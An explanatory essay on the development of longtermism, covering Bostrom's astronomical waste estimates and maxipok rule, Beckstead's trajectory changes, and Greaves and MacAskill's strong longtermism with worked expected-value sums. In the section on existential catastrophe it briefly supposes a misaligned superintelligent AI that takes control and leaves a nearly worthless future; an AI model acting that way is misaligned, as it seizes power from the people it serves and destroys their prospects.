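# From Astronomical Waste and Maxipok to Strong Longtermism: How the Argument Was Rebuilt

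## What ideas and texts does the argument start from?

Longtermism is the view that people today should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes. "Far" usually means more than a century away, and often millions or billions of years. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave an early argument for taking such spans seriously. He argued that the future could hold so many happy lives that a utilitarian should care above all about humanity's chance of reaching it safely. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2019) set out to rebuild the argument on wider foundations. Their thesis, strong longtermism, is roughly that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. The two versions overlap a good deal but do not rest on the same premises, and it is disputed whether the newer one still puts preventing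 catastrophe first.

Both versions use a handful of ideas from ethics and decision theory.

### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3. The ticket never pays exactly £3, but someone who goes by expected value will buy it at £2 and refuse it at £4. The same calculation applies to lives, so a 1% chance of saving 300 people has the same expected value as saving three people for certain, although some philosophers reject such trades when the probability is very small.

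The probabilities here are degrees of belief, since nobody can count how often civilisations like ours destroy themselves. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead had only the knowledge of their day. Greaves and MacAskill likewise judge options *ex ante*, meaning by the information available at the time of the decision.

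### Value and duty

Axiology is the theory of which outcomes are better than others, and it does not by itself determine what anyone ought to do. Suppose a child asks you to wade into a shallow pond to fetch a football. The child would gain 10 units of joy, and you would lose 8 units in ruined clothes. Wading in would make things better by 2 units, but one can reasonably deny that you have a duty to do it. If instead the child is drowning, and the figures are 10,000 and 8, you plainly must go in. The example comes from Greaves and colleagues, who take the drowning child from Peter Singer. The numbers are illustrative.

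So even if the far future dominates the value of our options, we need a further argument to get from what is best to what we must do. Greaves and MacAskill defend a separate thesis about each.

### Total utilitarianism and person-affecting views

Total utilitarianism, as a theory of value, ranks outcomes by the sum of the welfare in them. A world of ten people, each with a welfare of 5, has a total of 50. Adding ten more people at the same level, without changing the welfare of the first ten, raises the total to 100, so a total utilitarian concludes that the larger world is better.

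On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The smaller world is therefore not worse, because it is no worse for the original ten people and cannot be worse for the ten extra people, who do not exist in it. Greaves and colleagues adapt a slogan from the philosopher Jan Narveson to say that people who hold this view care about "making lives good but not about making good lives".

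The disagreement matters greatly for extinction. If a disaster kills all ten people in the first world, their deaths can count as a loss on both views, but the lives that would have come afterwards count as a further loss only on the total view.

Total utilitarians in this debate also hold that it makes no difference when a life takes place. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now, and they think one should clearly save the two. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged in 2019 that a theory that discounts welfare merely for being later would block the argument at the start. Even a discount rate of 1% a year would place about 63% of the value of a steady and endless future within its first hundred years.

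### Existential catastrophe and extinction

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) in substance defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or permanently and drastically damage what that life might become. An existential catastrophe is an event that actually causes such an end or such damage. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk differs little from the 2013 one.

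Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 units and extinction tomorrow leaves 0. A global tyranny that keeps humanity alive for a billion years but realises only 1 of the 100 units is also an existential catastrophe. A war that kills a billion people is not one if civilisation recovers within a few centuries and goes on to realise 99. The test is whether the loss is permanent, not how horrific the event is. In 2002 Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style Reich as an "endurable" disaster, provided it lasted only a decade or so. The definition gives no threshold for "drastic", so it is less clear whether a future worth 60 units would count as an existential catastrophe.

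MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, point out that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. To show that it is not necessary, they describe a misaligned superintelligent AI, which is far more capable than people and has aims that conflict with ours. It takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Extinction is not sufficient because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species. If our descendants alter themselves until they are no longer *Homo sapiens*, the species will be extinct, but the change might be very good.

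### Parfit's three outcomes

The idea that extinction is a special kind of loss is older than Bostrom's papers. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater.

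If only deaths count, most people are right. In a world of eight billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion. Killing everyone adds 80 million deaths, so the first step is 99 times as large as the second.

Parfit compared the two wars by how much of the future each would destroy. He wrote that the Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, the part that has already happened would take up a fraction of a second (0.43 seconds, if we count 5,000 years out of a billion). The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people might rebuild and live out the rest of the day, but a war that killed everyone would end it. Bostrom quotes the passage at length in the 2013 paper and adds an estimate. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be at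 least 10^16 lives of normal length, which is more than a million future lives for every person now alive.

The comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war recover. If they never rebuild, that war also counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's classification, as a case of permanent stagnation, and most of the difference between the two wars disappears. The comparison also depends on counting people who would exist only if humanity survived. On a person-affecting view, the second step consists mainly of 80 million deaths, and the answer Parfit attributed to most people stands. Finally, the comparison assumes that future lives would be worth living on the whole, since someone who expects them to be mostly bad has no reason to regret their absence.

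### The texts

Bostrom's three papers, a doctoral dissertation and the successive versions of one paper by Greaves and MacAskill carry most of the argument. In order of date:

- 2002: Bostrom's *Existential Risks* appears in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. It contains the first definition of existential risk and the first statement of maxipok, the rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom was at Yale at the time.
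- 2003: *Astronomical Waste* appears in the journal *Utilitas*.
- 2013: *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* appears in *Global Policy*.
- 2013: Nick Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a dissertation at Rutgers University, argues that what matters most is the general trajectory of our descendants over millions, billions and trillions of years.
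- 2019: Greaves and MacAskill release *The Case for Strong Longtermism* in September as a working paper, with the label "Work in Progress".
- 2021: Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, issue a second version in June under the same title. They reword the central thesis, so it matters which version a critic has in view.
- 2025: The paper comes out as a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access volume from Oxford University Press.
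- 2026: MacAskill and Assadi publish *Beyond Existential Risk* on 21 January. They argue that maxipok is mistaken even if strong longtermism is true.

A "trajectory", in Beckstead's sense, can improve in ways that have nothing to do with survival, for example if later generations have better institutions or happier lives. A short guide to the literature at PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, therefore separates longtermism from the claim that preventing human extinction is particularly valuable. Someone can accept longtermism without accepting that claim, if what is best for the long-term future is higher welfare for the people in it.

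### The institutes

Much of this work came out of two research institutes at Oxford, both now closed. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 for an initial term of three years, and it lasted nineteen. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, a date also given in Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

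Of the texts from 2013 and earlier, only Bostrom's *Global Policy* paper came out of the institute, though people sometimes credit it with the whole early literature. Bostrom wrote the 2002 and 2003 papers before the institute existed, and the institute labels both "pre-FHI" in its own list of key papers. Beckstead's dissertation is from Rutgers and dates from May 2013. By that July, he had recently become a research fellow at the institute (Muehlhauser 2013, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*).

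The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Greaves and MacAskill both worked there, and it published their working papers. Its staff also included critics of the argument, such as David Thorstad, who wrote "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk". Thorstad, Greaves and Jacob Barrett edited *Essays on Longtermism*, which came out on 2 September 2025.

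MacAskill and Assadi published their 2026 article through Forethought, a research organisation. MacAskill was already a senior research fellow there in March 2025, as well as an associate professor at Oxford (Tremlett 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*).

### "Informal" and "rigorous"

Bostrom's version of the argument, *Astronomical Waste*, appeared in an academic journal from the start. (The publisher's page shows the date 26 January 2009, which is when the paper went online, not when it first appeared.) Greaves and MacAskill, who say that they make the argument "more rigorous", circulated *The Case for Strong Longtermism* as a working paper for six years. It became a standard reference in that form and then came out as a book chapter.

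Bostrom states his premises informally. In the 2013 paper, he assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it does not matter when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. He says these assumptions could be relaxed but considers only the simplest case. Greaves and MacAskill start from similar assumptions in 2021, but they list them, examine whether the conclusion needs each one, and prove in an appendix that their thesis follows from a premise about the size of the available benefits.

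## What did Bostrom argue in 2003 and 2013?

*Astronomical Waste* begins with the energy that stars are giving off into empty space, which could have supported people with good lives. More of that energy is lost every year that humanity has not yet spread beyond the Earth. Bostrom estimates that the loss is enormous, but argues that utilitarians should worry more about reducing existential risk.

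### The argument of 2003 in steps

Bostrom does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. With advanced technology, the resources within our reach could support an enormous number of people.
2. Those people would have lives worth living.
3. Value adds up across people, and a life does not count for less because it comes later.
4. So every delay in settling the universe loses an enormous amount of value.
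5. The resources will last for billions of years, while nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades.
6. An existential catastrophe would lose all or nearly all of the value, because settlement would never happen or would come to very little.
7. We should choose the option with the highest expected value.
8. So even a slight change in the probability of settlement outweighs any change we could make to its date, and utilitarians should put reducing existential risk first.

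The first four steps alone imply that utilitarians should speed up technology as much as they can. Bostrom draws that conclusion at first, but reverses it when he brings in the risk of failure.

### How many lives?

The estimates in *Astronomical Waste* cover the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains about 10^13 stars. Bostrom takes from the futurist Robert Bradbury the figure that computers built around one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and he assumes that simulating a human brain takes at most 10^17. The number of minds that could run at once is then

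10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

If each person lives for about a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10^28 lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. Delay loses lives because the stars burn out whether or not anyone is using them, so a civilisation that arrives a second later has a second less in which to use them.

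Bostrom also gives a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated brain would have a mind. It assumes 10^10 biological humans around an average star. That makes 10^23 people at any one time, and a loss of over 10^13 lives for each second of delay, which is more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

Bostrom also mentions a much higher estimate of 10^46 lives per century, based on the rate at which entropy increases. He sets it aside because it assumes a civilisation could put all the lost energy to good use, and no known technology comes close to that. The exact numbers do not matter to him as long as they are huge.

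### Why risk outweighs delay

Suppose that humanity could use the resources at a steady rate for a billion years, and call the total value V. A one-year delay loses one billionth of V. Raising the probability of this future by one percentage point gains one hundredth of V, so a 10-million-year delay would lose the same amount. Galaxies last for billions of years, which is why Bostrom says that one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

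Risk would outweigh delay by the same factor even if each star could support only ten people, because the number of lives cancels out of this comparison. The large population figures matter when we compare existential risk with other causes, such as curing a disease, whose benefits do not grow with the size of the future.

The calculation also assumes that success is otherwise certain. If the probability of ever settling the universe is 50%, a year's delay loses half as much expected value, and raising that probability by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding 20 million years of delay.

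Discounting makes a much bigger difference. Bostrom says that his conclusion would survive "some degree" of time-discounting, but he says this while arguing that the waste is enormous, before he compares risk with delay. At a discount rate of 1% a year, postponing the whole future by a year lowers its present value by about 1%. A percentage point of risk is then worth about one year of delay instead of 10 million. At 0.1%, it is worth about ten years. The claim that safety matters more than speed therefore holds only if the discount rate is very close to zero.

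Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. In the abstract of *Astronomical Waste*, he even says they should focus all their efforts on it. He thinks others should also care about the waste, including people who value noble character, close relationships or beauty as well as happiness, provided that what they value adds up across people. For someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist whatever we do, he thinks the speed of technological development also matters.

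### What the 2013 paper adds

Ten years later, Bostrom starts from a general way of sorting risks. A risk has a scope (how many people it affects), a severity (how badly it affects them) and a probability. Existential risks have the widest scope, since they affect all or almost all future generations, and they are "crushing", which means that they kill people or drastically and permanently lower their quality of life. He divides them into four classes by reference to technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible:

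- **Human extinction.** Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation might collapse for good, level off under a regime that blocks new technology, or go through collapse and recovery again and again.
- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity gets there, but in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich world in which machines have replaced people but are not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.
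- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them permanently, for instance in a meeting with hostile aliens.

The 2002 paper also had four classes, which Bostrom called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The newer scheme is easier to apply because it defines its classes by technological maturity, where the older one used "posthumanity". One can tell whether humanity has died out or stagnated without a theory of value, but recognising the last two classes still requires a value judgement, such as whether a realised future is badly flawed. The definition does not guarantee that an existential catastrophe is bad, since Bostrom counts every premature extinction as one but allows that on some theories a few would be fairly benign.

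He then estimates what would be lost. His most cautious figure is the 10^16 lives that the Earth alone could hold. For biological humans across the reachable universe, he estimates 10^34 years of life. For minds running on computers, he estimates 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of a hundred years each.

One can rebuild the larger figures from his endnotes. He assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, or 10^18 years of life per planet. A total of 10^34 years therefore implies 10^16 such planets and about 10^19 stars. If each star powers 10^42 operations per second for five billion years (1.6 × 10^17 seconds), the total is about 1.6 × 10^78 operations. At 10^17 operations per second for each mind, that comes to 1.6 × 10^61 seconds of experience, or about 5 × 10^53 years, close to the stated 10^54. The paper equates 10^54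 years with only 10^71 operations, which appears to be a failure to convert years into seconds, but this does not affect the number of lives.

The figures also agree with those of 2003. On these assumptions, the reachable universe has about a million times as many stars as the Virgo Supercluster, and five billion years is 50 million centuries. Multiplying the 2003 figure of 10^38 lives per century by a million and then by 50 million gives 5 × 10^51 lives.

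### Checking the sums

Bostrom uses these totals to value very small reductions in risk. With 10^16 lives at stake, reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is worth 10^8 lives, which matches his statement that it is worth at least a hundred times a million lives.

His second sum is more extreme. He gives the figure of 10^52 lives only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. He then considers a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point:

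10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20.

The product is 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives, but Bostrom says that the reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20. His answer is too small by a factor of ten billion. A reader raised the discrepancy in a forum thread, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another user redid the multiplication and also got 10^30. The online and journal versions have the same wording, so the error did not come from copying the paper to the web.

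The correction makes the case for reducing risk look stronger, but an error of ten billion in either direction would hardly change the argument. It matters much more whether one should multiply a probability of 10^-20 by 10^50 lives at all. Bostrom is careful on this point, writing only that one "might" argue from these sums that the tiniest reduction in risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He warns in an endnote that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unsolved problems.

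Saving a billion lives would also change the level of existential risk, and in the same passage Bostrom writes that this side effect almost certainly matters more than the lives themselves. He does not say whether it would raise or lower the risk.

### Reasons that do not depend on the numbers

The 2013 paper also gives some non-utilitarian reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project that includes science, art and the search for a better society. An existential catastrophe would end or cripple that project. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us, and that most people would probably support prevention if they thought it over.

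A further reason is uncertainty about value. We may not yet know what a very good future would look like, so it makes sense to keep our options open until our descendants understand more. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Hovering saves fuel for a while, but the rocket crashes when the fuel runs out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. In the same way, he thinks humanity should look for a path that leads safely to technological maturity rather than try to stay as it is.

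These arguments give us reason to avoid catastrophe, but none of them implies that doing so is thousands of times more important than everything else. Bostrom accepts that the priority of avoiding catastrophe "may vary substantially" between moral theories. He still needs the population figures to support the stronger claim.

### Maxipok

In 2013 Bostrom stated maxipok, whose name is a contraction of the rule, as maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He had used almost the same words in 2002, with "okay" for "OK" and "disaster" for "catastrophe", so the rule predates the calculations in both the 2003 and 2013 papers.

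In 2002 Bostrom had instead based the rule on the high probability of existential disaster, without counting future lives. He surveyed dangers including nuclear war, engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence, and concluded that it would be misguided to put the probability of such a disaster below 25%, though he presented this as a subjective opinion. He argued that a large probability of an enormous loss was enough to make prevention "a dominant consideration". Future generations were only a further factor, whose size would depend on how much one discounts the future.

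By 2013, Bostrom's argument depends more on the size of the future than on the probability of extinction. He reports that people who have studied the question typically put existential risk at 10–20% this century, but the evidence is thin. One informal poll of experts gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100, and he warns that the respondents may not be representative. He also cites the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year. That is about 9.5% over a century, but the Review used the number to calculate a discount rate.

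In both papers Bostrom contrasts maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Whatever we do, the worst case includes extinction, since a vacuum collapse that began in a distant galaxy could reach us at any moment. Under maximin, we should therefore do whatever is best if the end is near, which Bostrom jokes would mean we should all start partying. Maxipok avoids this because it depends on how probable survival is.

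He puts several limits on the rule:

- It is "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are other moral ends besides preventing catastrophe. It is meant to help people set priorities, since altruism is scarce and much of it goes to projects that feel good but achieve little.
- It applies when we act from "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". The 2002 version had asked only for "concern", and the added word matters. A mother choosing between her own child's treatment and a donation to asteroid research is not acting from impersonal concern, so maxipok does not tell her what to do.
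- Preventing catastrophe is "a dominant consideration", which is weaker than the advice to utilitarians in 2003 to devote all their efforts to it.

Critics sometimes have the stronger version of maxipok in mind. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes maxipok in its abstract as making existential risk reduction the "sole priority" of altruists who are impartial about time. That description is closer to the abstract of Bostrom's 2003 paper than to his 2013 wording.

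Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an Oxford conference, compares maxipok to the way chess players judge a position. No player can follow every line to the end of the game, so players rely on rough signs such as how many pieces they have left. Maxipok is a similar shortcut for people who cannot calculate all the effects of their actions. Bostrom says it depends on empirical assumptions and will sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, if there were a serious chance of a future much worse than extinction, it might be right to accept slightly more existential risk to avoid that future. He also mentions smaller changes to the course of the future, which the rule leaves out.

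### What the argument states and what it leaves out

Bostrom explicitly assumes that value adds up across people, that it should be discounted little or not at all for time, and that future lives will be worth living. He calls the last assumption weak, because most people think that even present lives are usually worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. But such a civilisation might not provide them, and the expected value of the future depends on what it would do.

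The argument also needs four things that he does not list among its premises.

Bostrom concluded in 2003 that if we can affect the probability of settlement even slightly, that effect outweighs any change in its date. Someone could accept this and still not know what to do. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (Beckstead 2014) sets out the argument in steps and includes the missing premise that some of our actions reduce existential risk "in not-ridiculously-small ways".

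In 2002 Bostrom suggested actions such as tracking asteroids, reviewing dangerous physics experiments in advance, and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but he did not estimate how much any of them would help. In 2013 he suggested that the most cost-effective step might be to fund more research, and said that the problem of minimising existential risk "has no known solution".

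It can be hard to know whether an action helps or harms. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom considers whether to fund nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. It could be used to make terrible weapons, so perhaps we should not fund it. But if responsible people hold back, irresponsible ones may develop it first. On the other hand, it may be safer to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology, which is a reason to oppose the funding. The recommendation changes several times, and he sees no reason to think it would not change again.

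**Risk stays low after we survive.** Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives assumes that humanity lasts a billion years. If we avoided catastrophe this century but faced a 20% risk in every later one, we should expect to survive only about four more centuries on average. Bostrom gives reasons for thinking that the risk will fall once humanity reaches technological maturity. A disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilisation spread over many, there would be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could see trouble coming. But these reasons have little bearing on the time before maturity, which could be long. He also acknowledges that valuing a reduction in risk now requires an estimate of the probability of later ruin, but his sums don't include one.

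**Tiny probabilities count in full.** The main example in the 2003 comparison does not need this assumption, since a percentage point is not a tiny probability. But the claim that even the slightest effect is decisive does need it, and the 2013 calculation with a probability of 10^-20 depends on it entirely. Someone who ignores chances that small can still care a great deal about existential risk, but only if they believe that we can reduce it by a noticeable amount.

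In the 2003 calculation, humanity either settles the universe or does not. Maxipok similarly treats futures without catastrophe as roughly equal in value. Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a future without catastrophe is worth 100 units on average, and a catastrophe leaves 0. The expected value is 80. One project raises the chance to 81%, which raises the expected value to 81. Another leaves the chance unchanged but makes futures without catastrophe 5% better, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 105 = 84. Maxipok favours the first project, although the second does more good.

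Maxipok would be a safe guide if nobody could carry out projects of the second kind, or if all futures without catastrophe were about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi call their precise version of this picture "Dichotomy", and Bostrom later said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. But in the 2013 paper he writes that a slightly more efficient use of resources in the long run might be worth a temporary fall in welfare now. On his figures, a future 1% better than another contains the equivalent of 10^50 extra lives, and maxipok gives no reason to prefer it if both avoid catastrophe.

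## What exactly do Greaves and MacAskill claim?

In both working papers, Greaves and MacAskill name Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* and Beckstead's 2013 dissertation as predecessors. They say that Beckstead argues from somewhat broader assumptions than Bostrom, and that several features of their own thesis already appear in his dissertation. Bostrom gave Beckstead comments in the early stages of the dissertation, and MacAskill read every chapter. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Beckstead published a brief version of the argument in 2019 in a volume that Greaves co-edited.

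### Beckstead's argument

Beckstead's "rough future-shaping argument" has five steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some of the things humanity could do would change the expected course of the future by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
4. If steps 2 and 3 are right, then what matters most is doing what is best for that long-run course.
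5. So that is what matters most.

Beckstead counts even a change that makes the future one millionth better, in expectation, as "not ridiculously small". By "matters" he means only how good the consequences are, leaving aside what anyone has a duty to do. He is also talking about priorities for the world as a whole, which may differ from what is best for a particular person. He says he is not very confident in the thesis, but thinks most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

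To put a value on a very long future, he divides history into periods, such as centuries, and imagines giving each one a score. He then needs four assumptions:

- **Additionality.** A period in which people exist and have good lives is better than a period in which nothing of value happens.
- **Period Independence.** By and large, the amount that a period adds to the value of history does not depend on how other periods go.
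- **Temporal Impartiality.** It makes no difference to a period's value when it occurs.
- **Risk Neutrality.** The value of an uncertain prospect is its expected value.

Together these let us add up the scores. A future of 100 trillion years contains a trillion centuries, so if those centuries are on average as good as the last one, the whole future is worth a trillion times as much. Making such a future one millionth better would be worth as much as a million such centuries.

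Period Independence is the least familiar of the four, and Beckstead defends it with a story. World leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that another people, who were numerous and had wonderful lives, planted life on Earth long ago. It would be strange for the leaders to decide that the system now matters much less because the universe has already contained so much good, but that follows if each additional good life adds less value than the one before.

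### What Beckstead loosened

Bostrom counts lives in his calculations, whereas Beckstead's assumptions don't specify what makes a period go well. Total utilitarians can accept Beckstead's assumptions, but so can some people who reject total utilitarianism.

Beckstead also made the argument depend less on existential risk. An x% risk of losing the whole future lowers its expected value by x%. Anything else that makes the whole future x% better is then just as valuable as removing the risk. One of his examples is teaching the next generation slightly better moral values, which might have a small but permanent effect on later societies.

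Beckstead distinguishes trajectory changes from merely speeding up development. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mainly brought the date forward. The US Constitution could easily have been a different document, and it is hard to change now that it exists, so Beckstead calls its adoption a trajectory change. He uses the term broadly enough to include preventing an existential catastrophe, as an extreme case.

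On this view, maxipok is a further empirical claim that Bostrom adds to the basic argument. Beckstead does not build it into his thesis, and in a section heading he recommends a focus on trajectory changes instead. He still thinks that, in practice, reducing existential risk may be the most attractive option, because it works even if we know very little about the far future. Smaller trajectory changes are much harder to plan. For example, nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. Beckstead therefore suggests indirect methods, such as better education and political systems.

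The argument can conflict with ordinary moral judgements even when humanity's survival is not at stake. Beckstead came to think it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. This depends on his guess about which effects spread furthest, and he says that nobody knows how ordinary good deeds affect the far future.

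### The definitions of 2019 and 2021

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill defined axiological strong longtermism (ASL) as the claim that, in "a wide class of decision situations", the best option overall is among the fairly small group of options with the best effects on the very long-run future. Short-run effects then do little more than break ties. Their main example was Shivani, a philanthropist who has $10,000 and wants to improve the world as much as possible by any means.

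The 2021 definition is about "the most important decision situations facing agents today". Greaves and MacAskill make two claims about these situations:

- **Clause (i).** Any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future.
- **Clause (ii).** Any option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

If clause (i) is true, we can start looking for the best options by considering only their far-future effects. But the clause could be true merely because the option that is best for the near future also happens to be best for the far future. Suppose that one charity does 100 units of good in the near future and 10 in the far future, and the only alternative does 5 and 1. The first charity satisfies clause (i), but clause (ii) rules this case out because most of that charity's value lies in the near future.

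The new definition no longer includes the claim about breadth. Suppose an official makes a hundred decisions in a month, two of them about how to spend money that could go to any cause. The 2021 thesis could be true even if far-future effects were decisive only in those two. Greaves and MacAskill apply the thesis to a society or an individual deciding how to spend resources, and to the choice of a career. They say ASL follows even if the two clauses hold for no other decisions.

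Greaves and MacAskill were more ambitious in 2019. They imagined a grantmaker choosing between two programmes that treat children for intestinal worms. One reaches more children per dollar, but the other works in a country with faster economic growth, so its benefits compound for longer. Counting those later effects could make the second programme the better choice. They admitted that this example covers decades, not millennia, and they dropped it in 2021. By then they thought it "possible, but far from obvious" that far-future effects also dominate in many other decisions, such as whether to have a child.

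Greaves and Tarsney examine this gap in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive view, but reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

The 2021 thesis is a substantial claim about the world. The word "important" doesn't make it true by definition, even though Greaves and MacAskill select their situations partly because so much future welfare depends on them. If nobody could predictably affect the far future, the most important decisions would be those with the largest near-future effects, and the thesis would be false.

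The thesis is also limited to "today". Greaves and MacAskill are not sure it would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects, since the most effective opportunities would be gone. In 2019 they thought it less likely to be true of a philanthropist living 100 or 1,000 years ago.

The 2021 thesis is stronger in one respect, because it covers every option that comes close to the best, while the 2019 definition covered only the best option. The 2021 definition also avoids a problem with the phrase "fairly small". If 60 out of 100 options were almost equally good for the far future, the group containing them would not be small, although each would still be near-best.

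### What the terms mean

Greaves and MacAskill call an option **near-best** if its benefit, measured from zero, is close to the maximum available. Suppose the best use of a budget does as much good as saving 200 lives. If near-best means within 10% of the maximum, an option must do at least as much good as saving 180 lives to qualify. They don't specify the exact percentage, or how many times larger a benefit must be to count as "much larger".

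**Ex ante** again means judged by the information available at the time of the decision. Greaves and MacAskill usually take ex ante value to be expected value, but the definition does not require this.

A benefit is an improvement on the **status quo**, meaning what would otherwise have happened. In the 2021 version of the paper, the status quo is that the money or time goes to waste. In the 2019 version, it was that Shivani leaves her money in the bank indefinitely. The choice of baseline can affect which options are near-best. If one option saves 200 lives and another saves 150, the second achieves 75% of the benefit of the first when the alternative is waste. But if the money would have saved 100 lives anyway, the options add 100 and 50 lives, so the second achieves only 50%. Greaves and MacAskill think other plausible baselines would not significantly affect their argument.

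The **far future** begins "a surprisingly long time" after the decision, and Greaves and MacAskill suggest 100 years. A single action can have effects both before and after that point. If we deflected an asteroid that would have killed everyone in 2060, the lives saved in 2060 would be a near-future benefit, and the lives of people in the year 3000 would be a far-future benefit. An insecticide-treated net that protects a child from malaria may also affect her distant descendants. Greaves and MacAskill do not estimate such effects, and they allow that distributing nets could be the best thing for the far future, though they think this unlikely.

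The exact date makes little difference if the future is long. In a future of a million years with a steady population, the first century contains 0.01% of the lives and the first thousand years contain 0.1%.

### The benefit ratio

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill began by comparing durations. If there is a 1% chance that civilisation lasts another billion years, that alone gives an expected future of 10 million years, 100,000 times as long as the next century. An action that improves the long-run future can therefore match the best short-run action even if its average effect per year is only about 1/100,000 as large. They called this a plausibility argument, because it does not show that anyone can have even that small an effect.

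The 2021 paper has a more direct premise, the benefit ratio (BR). BR is the claim that the greatest far-future benefit we can get without doing net harm in the near future is many times larger than the greatest near-future benefit we can get by any means. BR(n) is the claim that it is at least n times larger.

In an appendix, Greaves and MacAskill prove that BR implies both clauses of ASL, with one restriction on clause (i). To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose n = 10 and the greatest far-future benefit available without near-future harm is 100 units. Then no option can do more than 10 units of good in the near future.

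1. The option that produces the 100 units does no net harm in the near future, so it is worth at least 100 in total. The best option overall must be worth at least as much.
2. Consider any option that delivers at least 90% of the best available total. It must be worth at least 90.
3. No more than 10 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 80 come from the far future.
4. Since 80 is eight times 10, the option does at least eight times as much good in the far future as in the near future. This is clause (ii).
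5. Now remove every option that does net harm in the near future. The greatest far-future benefit that remains is 100 units, so our option delivers at least 80% of it. This is clause (i).

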